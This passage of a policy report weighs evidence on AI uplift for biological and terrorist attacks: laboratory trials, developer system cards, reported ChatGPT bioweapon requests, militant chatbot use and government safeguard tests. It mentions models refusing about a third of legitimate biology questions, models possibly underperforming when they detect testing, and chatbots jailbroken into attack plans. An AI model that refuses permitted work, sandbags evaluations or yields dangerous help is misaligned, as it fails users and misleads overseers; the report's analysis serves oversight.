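Models working alone have scored even higher. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's models, lists virology scores of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues put Opus 4.6 at about 42%, so small differences between published scores deserve little weight. Both Opus 4.6 scores are still roughly double the experts' score.

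### Anthropic's own trials

Developers also run trials and report them in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anterola and colleagues collected results from Anthropic's trials, in which people wrote laboratory protocols and graders scored them. Access to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, multiplied scores by 1.82. Access to Opus 4.5, released that November, multiplied them by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

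The samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for these figures. The apparent rise and the later fall could both be noise, and 1.97 is practically the same as 2. The figures are also ratios of scores, not of chances of success.

Anthropic ran two trials with Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models* describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the protocol trial, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and looked credible enough to carry out.

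The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, reports similar results. Anthropic asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert significant time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Such ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

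Anthropic also paired five PhD biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants who rated the task called it impossible without the model. But all the teams had the model, so the exercise measured how far AI closed the gap between generalists and specialists, not how much it helped either group.

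Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and treated the model as if it could. It also concluded that the model could not replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong, urges Anthropic to run larger tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments. These recommendations are reasonable because the company that wants to release the model also designs most of the tests and interprets the results.

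### Why the tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues did. The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so progress in AI can't explain the difference, but their tasks and participants differed.

A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and put them into words, while in a written test an expert has already done this in technical language. Hong and colleagues think this may be one reason why the models' test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. Novices also struggle to judge the replies. On one of the harder tasks in the trial, models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Anthropic likewise reported that Mythos 5.1's mistakes usually went uncorrected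 when the user didn't know how to challenge them.

Some knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Scoring also matters, because a test gives credit for each correct answer, while a single mistake can make a procedure fail. In the earlier invented example, the novice got each of five steps right 70% of the time. That novice would score 70% on a test but complete the procedure only about 17% of the time. Studies of written plans fall in between, because graders have to guess whether a stranger could carry out the plan.

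Novices may use AI models badly, so laboratory trials could understate how much the models can help, and written tests don't necessarily exaggerate it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, and two-fifths of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A terrorist who was better at using AI might gain more. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the easiest core task, so more practice with a chatbot would not necessarily have helped.

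### Refusals, newer models and suspicious ones

Safeguards complicate every comparison. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers, so their results show what the models can do, but a terrorist using the ordinary product might get less help. Zhang and colleagues left the usual safeguards in place, but 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. Zhang and colleagues infer that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That goes somewhat too far, since participants who met a refusal may not have mentioned it, but the finding is still a poor result for the safeguards of 2025.

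Refusals can also lower a capable model's score. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) put legitimate biology questions to four models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each refused about a third of them, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A test that counts refusals as wrong answers would therefore partly measure how often models refuse. Anthropic took several of its scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version without safeguards and found that even this version occasionally refused.

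A trial also takes so long that its results describe models people may no longer use. Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the laboratory trial, scored about 35% on the virology test, according to Anterola and colleagues. Within a year, Mythos Preview had reached 57.4%. The trial shows that better scores don't automatically produce better laboratory work, but it can't rule out that they eventually will. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large studies to find the points at which AI helps, then building quick tests of those points for each new model.

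A model may also detect that it is being tested and give less help. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the dip with Opus 4.6. The problem seems most serious in trials where the questions are openly about weapons. A novice's question about a failed laboratory task looks more like ordinary use, so a model has less evidence that it is being tested.

A study will tend to underestimate how much the best current model could help without safeguards if the model it tests is older, refuses requests or deliberately underperforms. Small samples can cause error in either direction, by hiding a real effect or showing a false one. If researchers run many small trials and people mostly remember the alarming results, the evidence that models help will look stronger than it is.

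### Which levels the studies tested

No study used the five levels of involvement, but their designs show roughly which ones they covered.

| Study | What it measured | Levels covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024 | Written plans and answers | 1 to 3 | Physical work |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plans for a set target | 1 to 3 | Physical work |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory tasks | 1 to 3 | Obtaining materials, delivery |
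| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory task | 1 to 3 | Obtaining materials, delivery |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers and computer work | 1 to 3 | Physical work |
| Anthropic, scenarios with Mythos 5.1 | Scenarios and plans | 1 to 4 | A group without AI |
| Virology Capabilities Test, models alone | Answers to expert questions | Knowledge needed for level 3 | A human user |

Level 4 appears only in Anthropic's scenarios, where the model helped scientifically trained staff choose a target and an approach. None of the trials with human participants let a model place orders, so level 5 is untested.

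The studies also don't separate levels 1, 2 and 3, because participants could ask the models anything. A better experiment would give one group a model that only quotes published sources, a second a model that also puts them in order, a third a model that troubleshoots freely, and a fourth only the internet. If the second and third groups did equally well, tailored advice would deserve less attention than it gets.

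### Results that could change someone's mind

Someone who wants to record every case in which AI was involved doesn't need evidence of uplift, so hardly any experimental result could change their mind. If one of the four people who completed the core tasks with AI carried out an attack, they would list it, even though five people completed the same tasks without AI. A very large trial showing no benefit at any level might persuade them that these entries teach developers little, but a null result from a small trial should not.

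Someone who attributes the harm to the person who chose it can accept every figure in these studies. The researchers gave all the volunteers their goal, so the trials provide no evidence about who decides to kill. Evidence that a model had given people a motive, or revived a plan they had abandoned, would challenge this view much more than a ratio of 5 in a laboratory trial.

Experimental results matter most to the counterfactual view. The best current estimate is that AI models help modestly with a typical laboratory task, but the interval includes no help at all. A trial of current models with about 320 people in each group could change this if it found that the models doubled the chance of success, or if an equivalence test ruled out any increase large enough to matter.

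The chat logs that Hong and colleagues kept may be the most useful data for people who think a material contribution is enough. The logs could show whether the four people who succeeded with AI had relied on its advice at the steps that mattered. If they had mostly followed videos and ignored the chatbot, its contribution would look trivial. If it had solved the problems that stopped others, it would have contributed materially, even though just as many people succeeded without it. The 19% of biology cases with expert-level instruction already matter on the material-contribution view, but hardly at all on the counterfactual one.

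People who hold developers responsible for foreseeable misuse need to know what safeguards achieve. Anthropic treats some of its models as able to help novices with known weapons, so it could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. The missing experiment would compare people using a safeguarded model, people using the same model without safeguards, and people using only the internet. If the safeguarded group did no better than the internet group while the unsafeguarded group did much better, leaving out the safeguards would look careless. If both AI groups did equally well, the families of an attack's victims would struggle to show that those safeguards would have saved anyone.

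## What recorded misuse and outside tests show

Controlled trials reveal little about people who already want to kill. Evidence from outside the laboratory fills part of that gap, but it mixes requests, answers, attempted attacks and deaths. A request shows that someone was interested, perhaps only idly. An accurate answer shows what the model can supply, but not that the user meant to act on it. With attempts and deaths, the intention is usually clear, but whether the chatbot made any difference is not.

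### Hundreds of requests to ChatGPT

The main evidence on requests about biological weapons comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 25, 2026, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it how to make and use biological weapons and poisons. Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal as saying that experts later judged some answers "deadly accurate".

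Hundreds of people made such requests, but nobody has published how many got a usable answer. Most of the requests concerned poisons, according to OpenAI figures in Antena 3's account of the *WSJ* report, so the number of people who asked about a weapon that could kill thousands may be much smaller.

One user asked how to make ricin, a highly toxic poison that international treaties ban. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions, and he later said that he intended to kill his parents. ChatGPT could have refused based on the request alone, but he had not yet stated his purpose when it answered. OpenAI was better able to judge his purpose, since it presumably had the whole conversation when it suspended his account. It suspended the other accounts too, but did not alert the authorities about any of them.

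OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could hurt people, evaluates them before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company says it contacts law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. It is hard to see how it applied that standard to a man who had asked for a poison and then named his victims. He may have been joking, but OpenAI took the conversation seriously enough to suspend him.

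OpenAI also had good reason to expect such requests. In June 2025 it warned that its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" in biology (Fortune, 2025). A month later it gave a similar warning about ChatGPT Agent, a feature that carries out everyday tasks for the user (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). The Decoder adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer and lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

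The biggest unknown in the story is what the users wanted. Pearl reads the Journal's report as strongly implying that these were ordinary users and not testers, but an ordinary user can be a novelist, a worried parent or a teenager trying to shock a chatbot. People put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Antena 3 reports that sources familiar with those conversations could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots' limits. Neither Pearl nor IBTimes UK mentions an attack by any of the ChatGPT users.

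The total also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice. That might include a careful terrorist who split his project into innocent-looking questions, even though a bored student who asked outright for a bioweapon would probably be counted.

Companies publish their own accounts of misuse, but they choose which cases to include. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging and fluent messages. Outsiders can check some of this account, because the victims still have the messages. But a user who asks about a pathogen and then does nothing leaves no trace outside the company. Much of the July 2026 case is public only because unnamed people talked to a newspaper.

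### Plots and militants

Attempted attacks are easier to count because they produce arrests and trials. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research centre, published a dataset of them in October 2026. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role, and counts at least eleven in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The centre looked for cases where chatbots were used to prepare attacks and excluded their use for propaganda.

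ICCT selected only plots that involved AI, so its dataset can't show whether attackers who use chatbots get further than those who don't. It can also be unclear how AI was involved. In August, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI "in the potential planning", which could mean anything from level 1 to level 5. ICCT names bioweapons among the risks that other researchers have studied, but the dataset's geographical limits exclude the best-documented recent plot with a biological toxin, which was in India.

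Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, has a longer list of 30 cases in which more than 70 people died, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was a car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 that killed at least a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism says the attackers' engineer had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The total counts deaths in attacks where AI played some part, and far fewer of those people would have lived without it unless the chatbots were decisive every time. The engineer may well have learned more from YouTube than from ChatGPT, as the novices did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

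The best evidence about what militants think of chatbots comes from a Cambridge University project in Nigeria. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that a researcher named Juelich held nearly 60 interviews over about a year with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. Several said that members had used chatbots for technical information that could improve weapons and help plan attacks. The group held training sessions, reportedly led by people linked to the Islamic State, on getting useful answers and evading safety restrictions. "We used it a lot," said a former commander from its main faction.

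Unlike in the ChatGPT case, nobody doubts the intent to kill, but the evidence of what the chatbots contributed is weaker because these interviews rely on the memories of former members, who may exaggerate or misremember. In one example Pearl discusses, fighters asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles so that they could jump, practised a great deal, and then used them in an attack. He says a good book on motorcycles would probably have helped just as much. The published examples concern explosives, conventional weapons and tactics, and none involves biology.

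### The ricin plot in India

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad who was carrying illegal guns. They accused him and two other men of plotting to poison people in crowded places with ricin. The police said the doctor had done research, obtained equipment and raw materials, and begun preliminary processing, but they were still checking whether he had made any ricin (The Federal's *Ricin terror plot*).

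India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026. It alleges that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory and that handlers linked to the Islamic State promised him a leading position in South Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. No court has yet tested these allegations, as IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* points out.

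There is little reported evidence of AI's role in the case. Inc., citing the Indian Express, reports that officials recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history, but it doesn't say what he asked or what answers he got. Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case* describes the charges without mentioning a chatbot, although investigators were still examining digital evidence at the time. A prosecutor has little need to prove that a chatbot helped if the case against the doctor is strong without it. Criminal files may therefore be a poor source of evidence on AI involvement, even when the police have the chat logs.

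### Transcripts from experts

In April 2026 the New York Times described conversations in which chatbots had given scientists alarming advice. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. Relman said that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons*. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company then added safety measures, but he thought they were inadequate.

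This is the clearest recorded example of level 4 in biology, and developers will now find it harder to call such suggestions unforeseeable. But one expert's account of one model doesn't show how often this happens or whether the ideas would have worked.

More than a dozen experts shared transcripts with the Times. In transcripts from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, ChatGPT explained a way to spread biological material over an American city, Gemini ranked pathogens by the harm they could do to livestock industries, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin (Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*). Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants companies to limit more biological information to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

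Developers replied that many of the tests involved older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that they also said the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Inc. that the company recognised the risk and was building protections that would still allow AI to support research.

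The developers are right that plausible text can fall well short of what someone needs in order to act. Experts found technical errors in one of the longest answers, and a novice might not have noticed them. An expert also asks better questions than a novice would, so a transcript from Esvelt is weak evidence about what an untrained terrorist would get. The developers' argument is weaker for a trained attacker. Relman knows the field better than almost any terrorist, and the model still offered him ideas he hadn't asked for.

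### Tests of the safeguards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026. All four refused at first, but within 12 hours the investigators had four detailed attack plans, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Two were for bombings meant to kill as many people as possible, and two were for attacks on the electricity grid. None involved biology. One company's system locked the GAO's account, but only after the chatbot had supplied the information.

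The bombing plans included specific sites, dates and times. These details resemble level 4 only if the investigators didn't ask for them, which is unclear because the GAO has withheld its methods to avoid helping attackers.

The companies objected that the GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have produced the same material. This is correct as a point about uplift, but it doesn't answer the GAO's main finding, which is about safeguards. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful plans, and whether they refuse doesn't depend on what a search engine would return. The companies also said they had strengthened their protections since May.

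Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark covers many more models, and press reports of its results seem to conflict. In the first edition, published in July 2026, researchers put almost 2,400 prompts to 27 models, or about 90 each. They asked each question once and did not argue when a model refused (LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*). The second edition, published in October, used 627 questions and ranked 134 models (LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*).

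| Published figure | Edition | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| One third | July | Responses that would help a terrorist |
| Three in five | October | Models that failed |
| 41 of 134 | October | Models that gave four or more answers a terrorist could use as they stood |
| 24 of 134 | October | Models that fully answered a user who said he was a terrorist |
| 2 of 134 | October | Models that passed, both from Anthropic |

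ICCT describes the July result as a third of the models giving help. Tech Against Terrorism's founder, Adam Hadley, told LBC that the models helped with a third of the prompts, and his version is presumably right. The July average includes two open models without their safeguards, which complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests, according to The National. If every model received the same number of prompts, and complying counts as helping, the other 25 models helped with about 28% of their prompts.

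The October figure is higher mainly because it counts something else. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model fails if it gives "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scores below 90 out of 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 500 chance of giving such an answer to each of 500 questions. Its chance of failing is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%, although it refuses 99.8% of the time. This strict rule makes sense for weapons that could kill thousands, since a terrorist may need only one good answer, but it means that "three in five failed" doesn't describe how a typical model responds. Since only two models passed, around 50 must have fallen between passing and failing.

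The scores of the best-known chatbots aren't directly comparable either. In July, Claude scored 98, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83, but the researchers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer settings for the others. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence, Claude was one of only two chatbots out of ten that refused to help in more than half of their responses (TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*). But a chatbot that refuses a single blunt question may still comply when an investigator persists, as the GAO found with all four chatbots it tested.

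None of these tests measures uplift. Tech Against Terrorism comes closest, because it considers whether an answer goes beyond what an ordinary search would find. But this only compares texts, and the counterfactual view requires comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. Nobody tried to follow the answers or to write a competing plan using only a search engine. A model could fail the benchmark without improving a skilled attacker's chances, or pass it and still help someone who disguised his purpose over a long conversation. The tests are much better evidence about whether developers' safeguards work as the developers claim.

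### Five verdicts on two cases

Of the recorded cases, the July 2026 case is the closest to the test case where no attempt is known, and the ricin plot is the closest where an attempt was foiled. The table shows how the five views apply to both, assuming the prosecutors' account of the ricin plot is correct.

| View | ChatGPT requests, July 2026 | Ricin plot | Missing fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
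| Any involvement | A danger to record, probably not an incident | Hazard for the OECD; near harm for the AI Incident Database if ChatGPT had an important role | What ChatGPT told the doctor |
| The person who chose it | No known harm to attribute | The plotters are to blame | Whether ChatGPT gave anyone a motive |
| Added capability | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps small | What each user could have done without ChatGPT |
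| Material contribution | No known harm to contribute to | Depends on the answers and their use | Whether the doctor relied on the answers |
| Foreseeable misuse | OpenAI foresaw the misuse, but no victim is known | OpenAI could expect such misuse, but no victim is known | Whether reasonable safeguards would have stopped the help |

Record keepers disagree about how to classify the first case. Under the OECD's definition, answers that hurt nobody should count as a hazard. But the OECD's own monitor labels the case an incident, on the grounds that accurate instructions amount to a "direct or indirect cause of harm", although it identifies no one who was harmed (OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026)). An AI system wrote that explanation, and the page carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The label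 looks like a mistake, though it would be correct if one of the users did go on to poison somebody with ChatGPT's help.

People who hold the other views disagree about the July case mostly over whether to wait for harm. Because there is no harm to trace yet, those who blame the person who chose the harm have nobody to blame, and those who look for a material contribution cannot establish one. The developer's conduct already matters to people who care about foreseeable misuse, because OpenAI expected the problem and employees kept finding bad answers after release. They would still need to know what better safeguards were available at the time and how many useful answers those safeguards would have blocked.

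Any estimate of the danger depends heavily on the users' intentions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 people received instructions that raised a determined attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6%. If three of them meant to kill, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 3 × 0.04, or 0.12. If 30 of them did, it is 1.2, even though the answers and the uplift for each attacker are the same.

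The doctor's intention is the least doubtful part of the ricin plot. The court that refused him bail in August 2026 reasoned that a professional doctor could not be unaware of how serious ricin is (Chavda (2026), in *અમદાવાદ*). That fits Hart and Honoré's idea of an informed choice. By the prosecutors' account, his handlers, not a chatbot, drew him into the plot. For people who accept Hart and Honoré's view, the contents of his ChatGPT history would change very little.

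For the others, the answer depends on the missing chat history. If it contains only general questions about a well-known poison, the case is at level 1 and ChatGPT's contribution looks trivial. If it shows that the model corrected his mistakes over several weeks, and he followed the advice, the contribution was material and the database would have a good reason to list the plot as near harm. The history might also show whether OpenAI had flagged his account, which would matter in judging the company's conduct.

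The history alone would not show whether the doctor would have got just as far without ChatGPT. He might have, since he had medical training, money and foreign handlers. To estimate the difference ChatGPT made, investigators would have to find out what his handlers had taught him and what he had tried on his own before he asked.

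## What degree of involvement should trigger regulation

A court can dismiss a claim if it can't tell how much a chatbot contributed to an attack. But a regulator who waited for proof that an AI model had caused a biological attack might wait decades, and the proof would come only after many people had died.

### Acting on expected harm

Regulators can act earlier if they look at expected harm, the average harm per year given how often people try and how often they succeed. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack as

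expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one terrorist a year attempts a biological attack, that each successful attack kills 10,000 people, and that an AI model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. The model then raises expected deaths from 100 to 140 a year.

Nobody could show that the model had caused any particular attack. At these rates, a successful attack would happen about once every 71 years, and the probability that it would have failed without the model would be only about 29%, as in the earlier example with the same percentages. A rule that required attributable harm might therefore never apply to this model.

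A model can also affect the other two numbers. If easily available advice led to two attempts a year instead of one, expected deaths would rise to 280, and the model would be adding 180. Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases the model. They multiply the AI-enabled harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for ordinary public access through the company's servers, lower if only approved users have access, and potentially higher for open weights. If limiting access reduced the factor to 0.25 (another invented number), the original 40 extra deaths would fall to 10.

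The real numbers are far less certain than the example suggests. Suppose people agree only that attempts happen between once a decade and once a year, that the model raises the chance of success by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 to 100,000 people. The model then adds, on average, between one death a decade and 1,000 deaths a year. A company and its critics could each defend a different figure in that range.

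The formula also omits the harm that safeguards can cause. A filter that prevents 40 expected deaths a year does more harm than good if it delays a vaccine that would have saved more people. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make this comparison a legal standard. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. The definition contains no numbers, so independent assessors licensed by the government would have to decide how much to value benefits such as a vaccine that hasn't been invented yet.

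### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Regulators already set numerical limits on risk in other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether AI should have similar limits. It distinguishes a risk threshold, which is a limit on expected harm, from a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability at which extra safeguards are required.

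They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would choose a limit on risk, work out how a model could lead to harm, and then identify the abilities that would push the risk over the limit. In the invented case, a limit of ten extra expected deaths a year would allow an uplift of 0.1 percentage points. The company would work out which test results indicate an uplift of about that size, and a model that achieved them would need more safeguards.

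A limit on risk is attractive mainly because the public cares about risk, while an impressive ability may be harmless. Koessler and colleagues add that expected deaths can be compared across dangers, so a company would be less likely to be strict about biology and lax about cyberattacks by accident. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to discover the risk first and then decide it is acceptable. Companies can also look for cheaper or better safeguards, because the limit doesn't prescribe particular ones.

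But they don't want a risk estimate to settle the matter by itself. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers understand AI systems poorly. The information is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about terrorists. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has a reason to estimate low. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different parts of the risk, so that none can easily steer the total.

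Koessler and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose developers can't foresee or prevent everything people do with it. They accept the concern but think it shows only that regulators must specify which harms count. Limits on developers seem most justified to them when a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company between the developer and the user could be held accountable. The case of a terrorist using a developer's own chatbot to make a biological weapon meets both conditions.

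The lack of past attacks is a bigger problem in biology. Researchers can estimate cyber risk from breach reports and tests against real targets, and can correct a bad estimate when new figures arrive. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no such data for any of the three numbers in the formula.

This is a good reason not to close a company over an estimate of 11 deaths instead of 10, but it isn't a good reason to avoid estimates altogether. As Stelling and colleagues argue, a company that states no limit still chooses an acceptable level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, and that choice is harder for outsiders to examine. All 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

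### The companies' biological thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds for biological weapons. The table summarises the wording that Anterola and colleagues collected, which dates from April 2025 to April 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Degree of help | Baseline | Consequence | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | GPT-5.5 treated as High, April 2026 |
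| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables a new threat, or completes the technical work without human intervention | Not stated | A "highly dangerous" new threat, for the first route | OpenAI presented its GPT-5.5 tests as ruling it out |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and use them | Not stated | Potential for catastrophic damage | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
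| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and use them | Not stated | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Not crossed by Claude Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Not stated | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |

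The High and CB-1 thresholds both concern users like a terrorist without training. OpenAI and Anthropic both applied these thresholds as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 showed that the company was still treating its models this way in September 2026. These companies adopted extra safeguards because they could not prove that their models were safe, whereas a court would require the victims' families to prove their case.

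The invented case shows how much judgement the wording requires. A terrorist whose chance of success rises from 1% to 1.4% has received counterfactual help, but OpenAI would have to decide whether that help was "meaningful", and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether 40 expected deaths a year is "severe scale". Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model while both keeping their commitments.

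In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted that its own wording is a problem. It said that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1, and that on a very literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic did not think that reading captured the danger it was worried about, and said it would probably revise the text. Its interpretation may be sensible, but an outside auditor who applied the published wording would have reached a different result.

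None of the five thresholds specifically covers level 4, where the model proposes targets or methods. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold covers level 5, and an agent that ordered a few supplies would fall far short of completing all the technical work, as that threshold requires. The thresholds mostly concern how capable the person receiving help becomes, which fits the counterfactual view better than the other views.

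### Why biology has no common number

Different thresholds can lead companies to respond differently to similar dangers. Anterola and colleagues give an example from cybersecurity in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. OpenAI's policy had a cyber threshold, and the company responded to GPT-5.5 with extra safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so Mythos Preview did not formally trigger anything, even though it was the more capable model.

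As a remedy, they propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, with each company free to be stricter. For cyberattacks, they suggest using the simulated network. For biology, they looked for a test that covers the whole course of an attack, is accepted by experts across the industry, and still leaves room for the best models to score higher, but they found none.

Models already score near the maximum on one set of written questions about biological threats, so those questions can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Models can still improve their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it measures only one kind of knowledge. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closer to covering a whole attack, but Anthropic sets the rules and outsiders can't repeat the trials.

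Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold might look like, but they don't offer a working one. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much a model helps with each obstacle. A computer would then repeatedly draw random values from those ranges and combine them. Extra safeguards would be required if, at the 90th percentile of the results, the attacker's chance of success at least doubled and the improvement came from help with the practical and physical obstacles. Better access to information would not be enough, so help at levels 1 and 2 would rarely count.

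On the natural reading, a doubling in one simulated case out of ten would trigger the safeguards. This threshold is much more cautious than a civil court's. In the simple case described earlier, the victims' families must show the court that the chance of success probably more than doubled.

But a ratio is an odd trigger for a method that starts from expected harm. If the experts were certain that the model raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, the increase would not reach the threshold, even though it would add 40 expected deaths a year. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would reach it while adding 0.01 expected deaths a year. Regulators who adopt the ratio should also set a limit on the absolute increase.

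Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the proposal for attacks that cause mass casualties, while the California and New York laws start at a far lower number of casualties. An industry threshold designed for the largest attacks could miss a model that helps with smaller ones. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates as part of a project for the EU's AI Act.

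### Evidence that could justify acting

Without a reliable number, a regulator has to decide how much evidence each kind of action requires. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides evidence about malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. It doesn't assign a regulatory response to each stage, but it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for more burdensome actions.

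Plausibility means that a system could be used for a certain harm. Testers usually establish this by posing as attackers and trying to get the system to help. David Relman's conversation in which a chatbot planned a massacre is evidence of this kind. Such evidence could justify an order for further tests, a duty to keep records, or a short delay before a wider release, but not much more, since a search engine might have been just as useful.

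If a system fails to help once, that doesn't prove it is safe. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a better prompt, a second try or an added tool may reveal abilities that the first testers missed. A company that runs a small test and finds nothing should expect a regulator to ask how thorough the test was.

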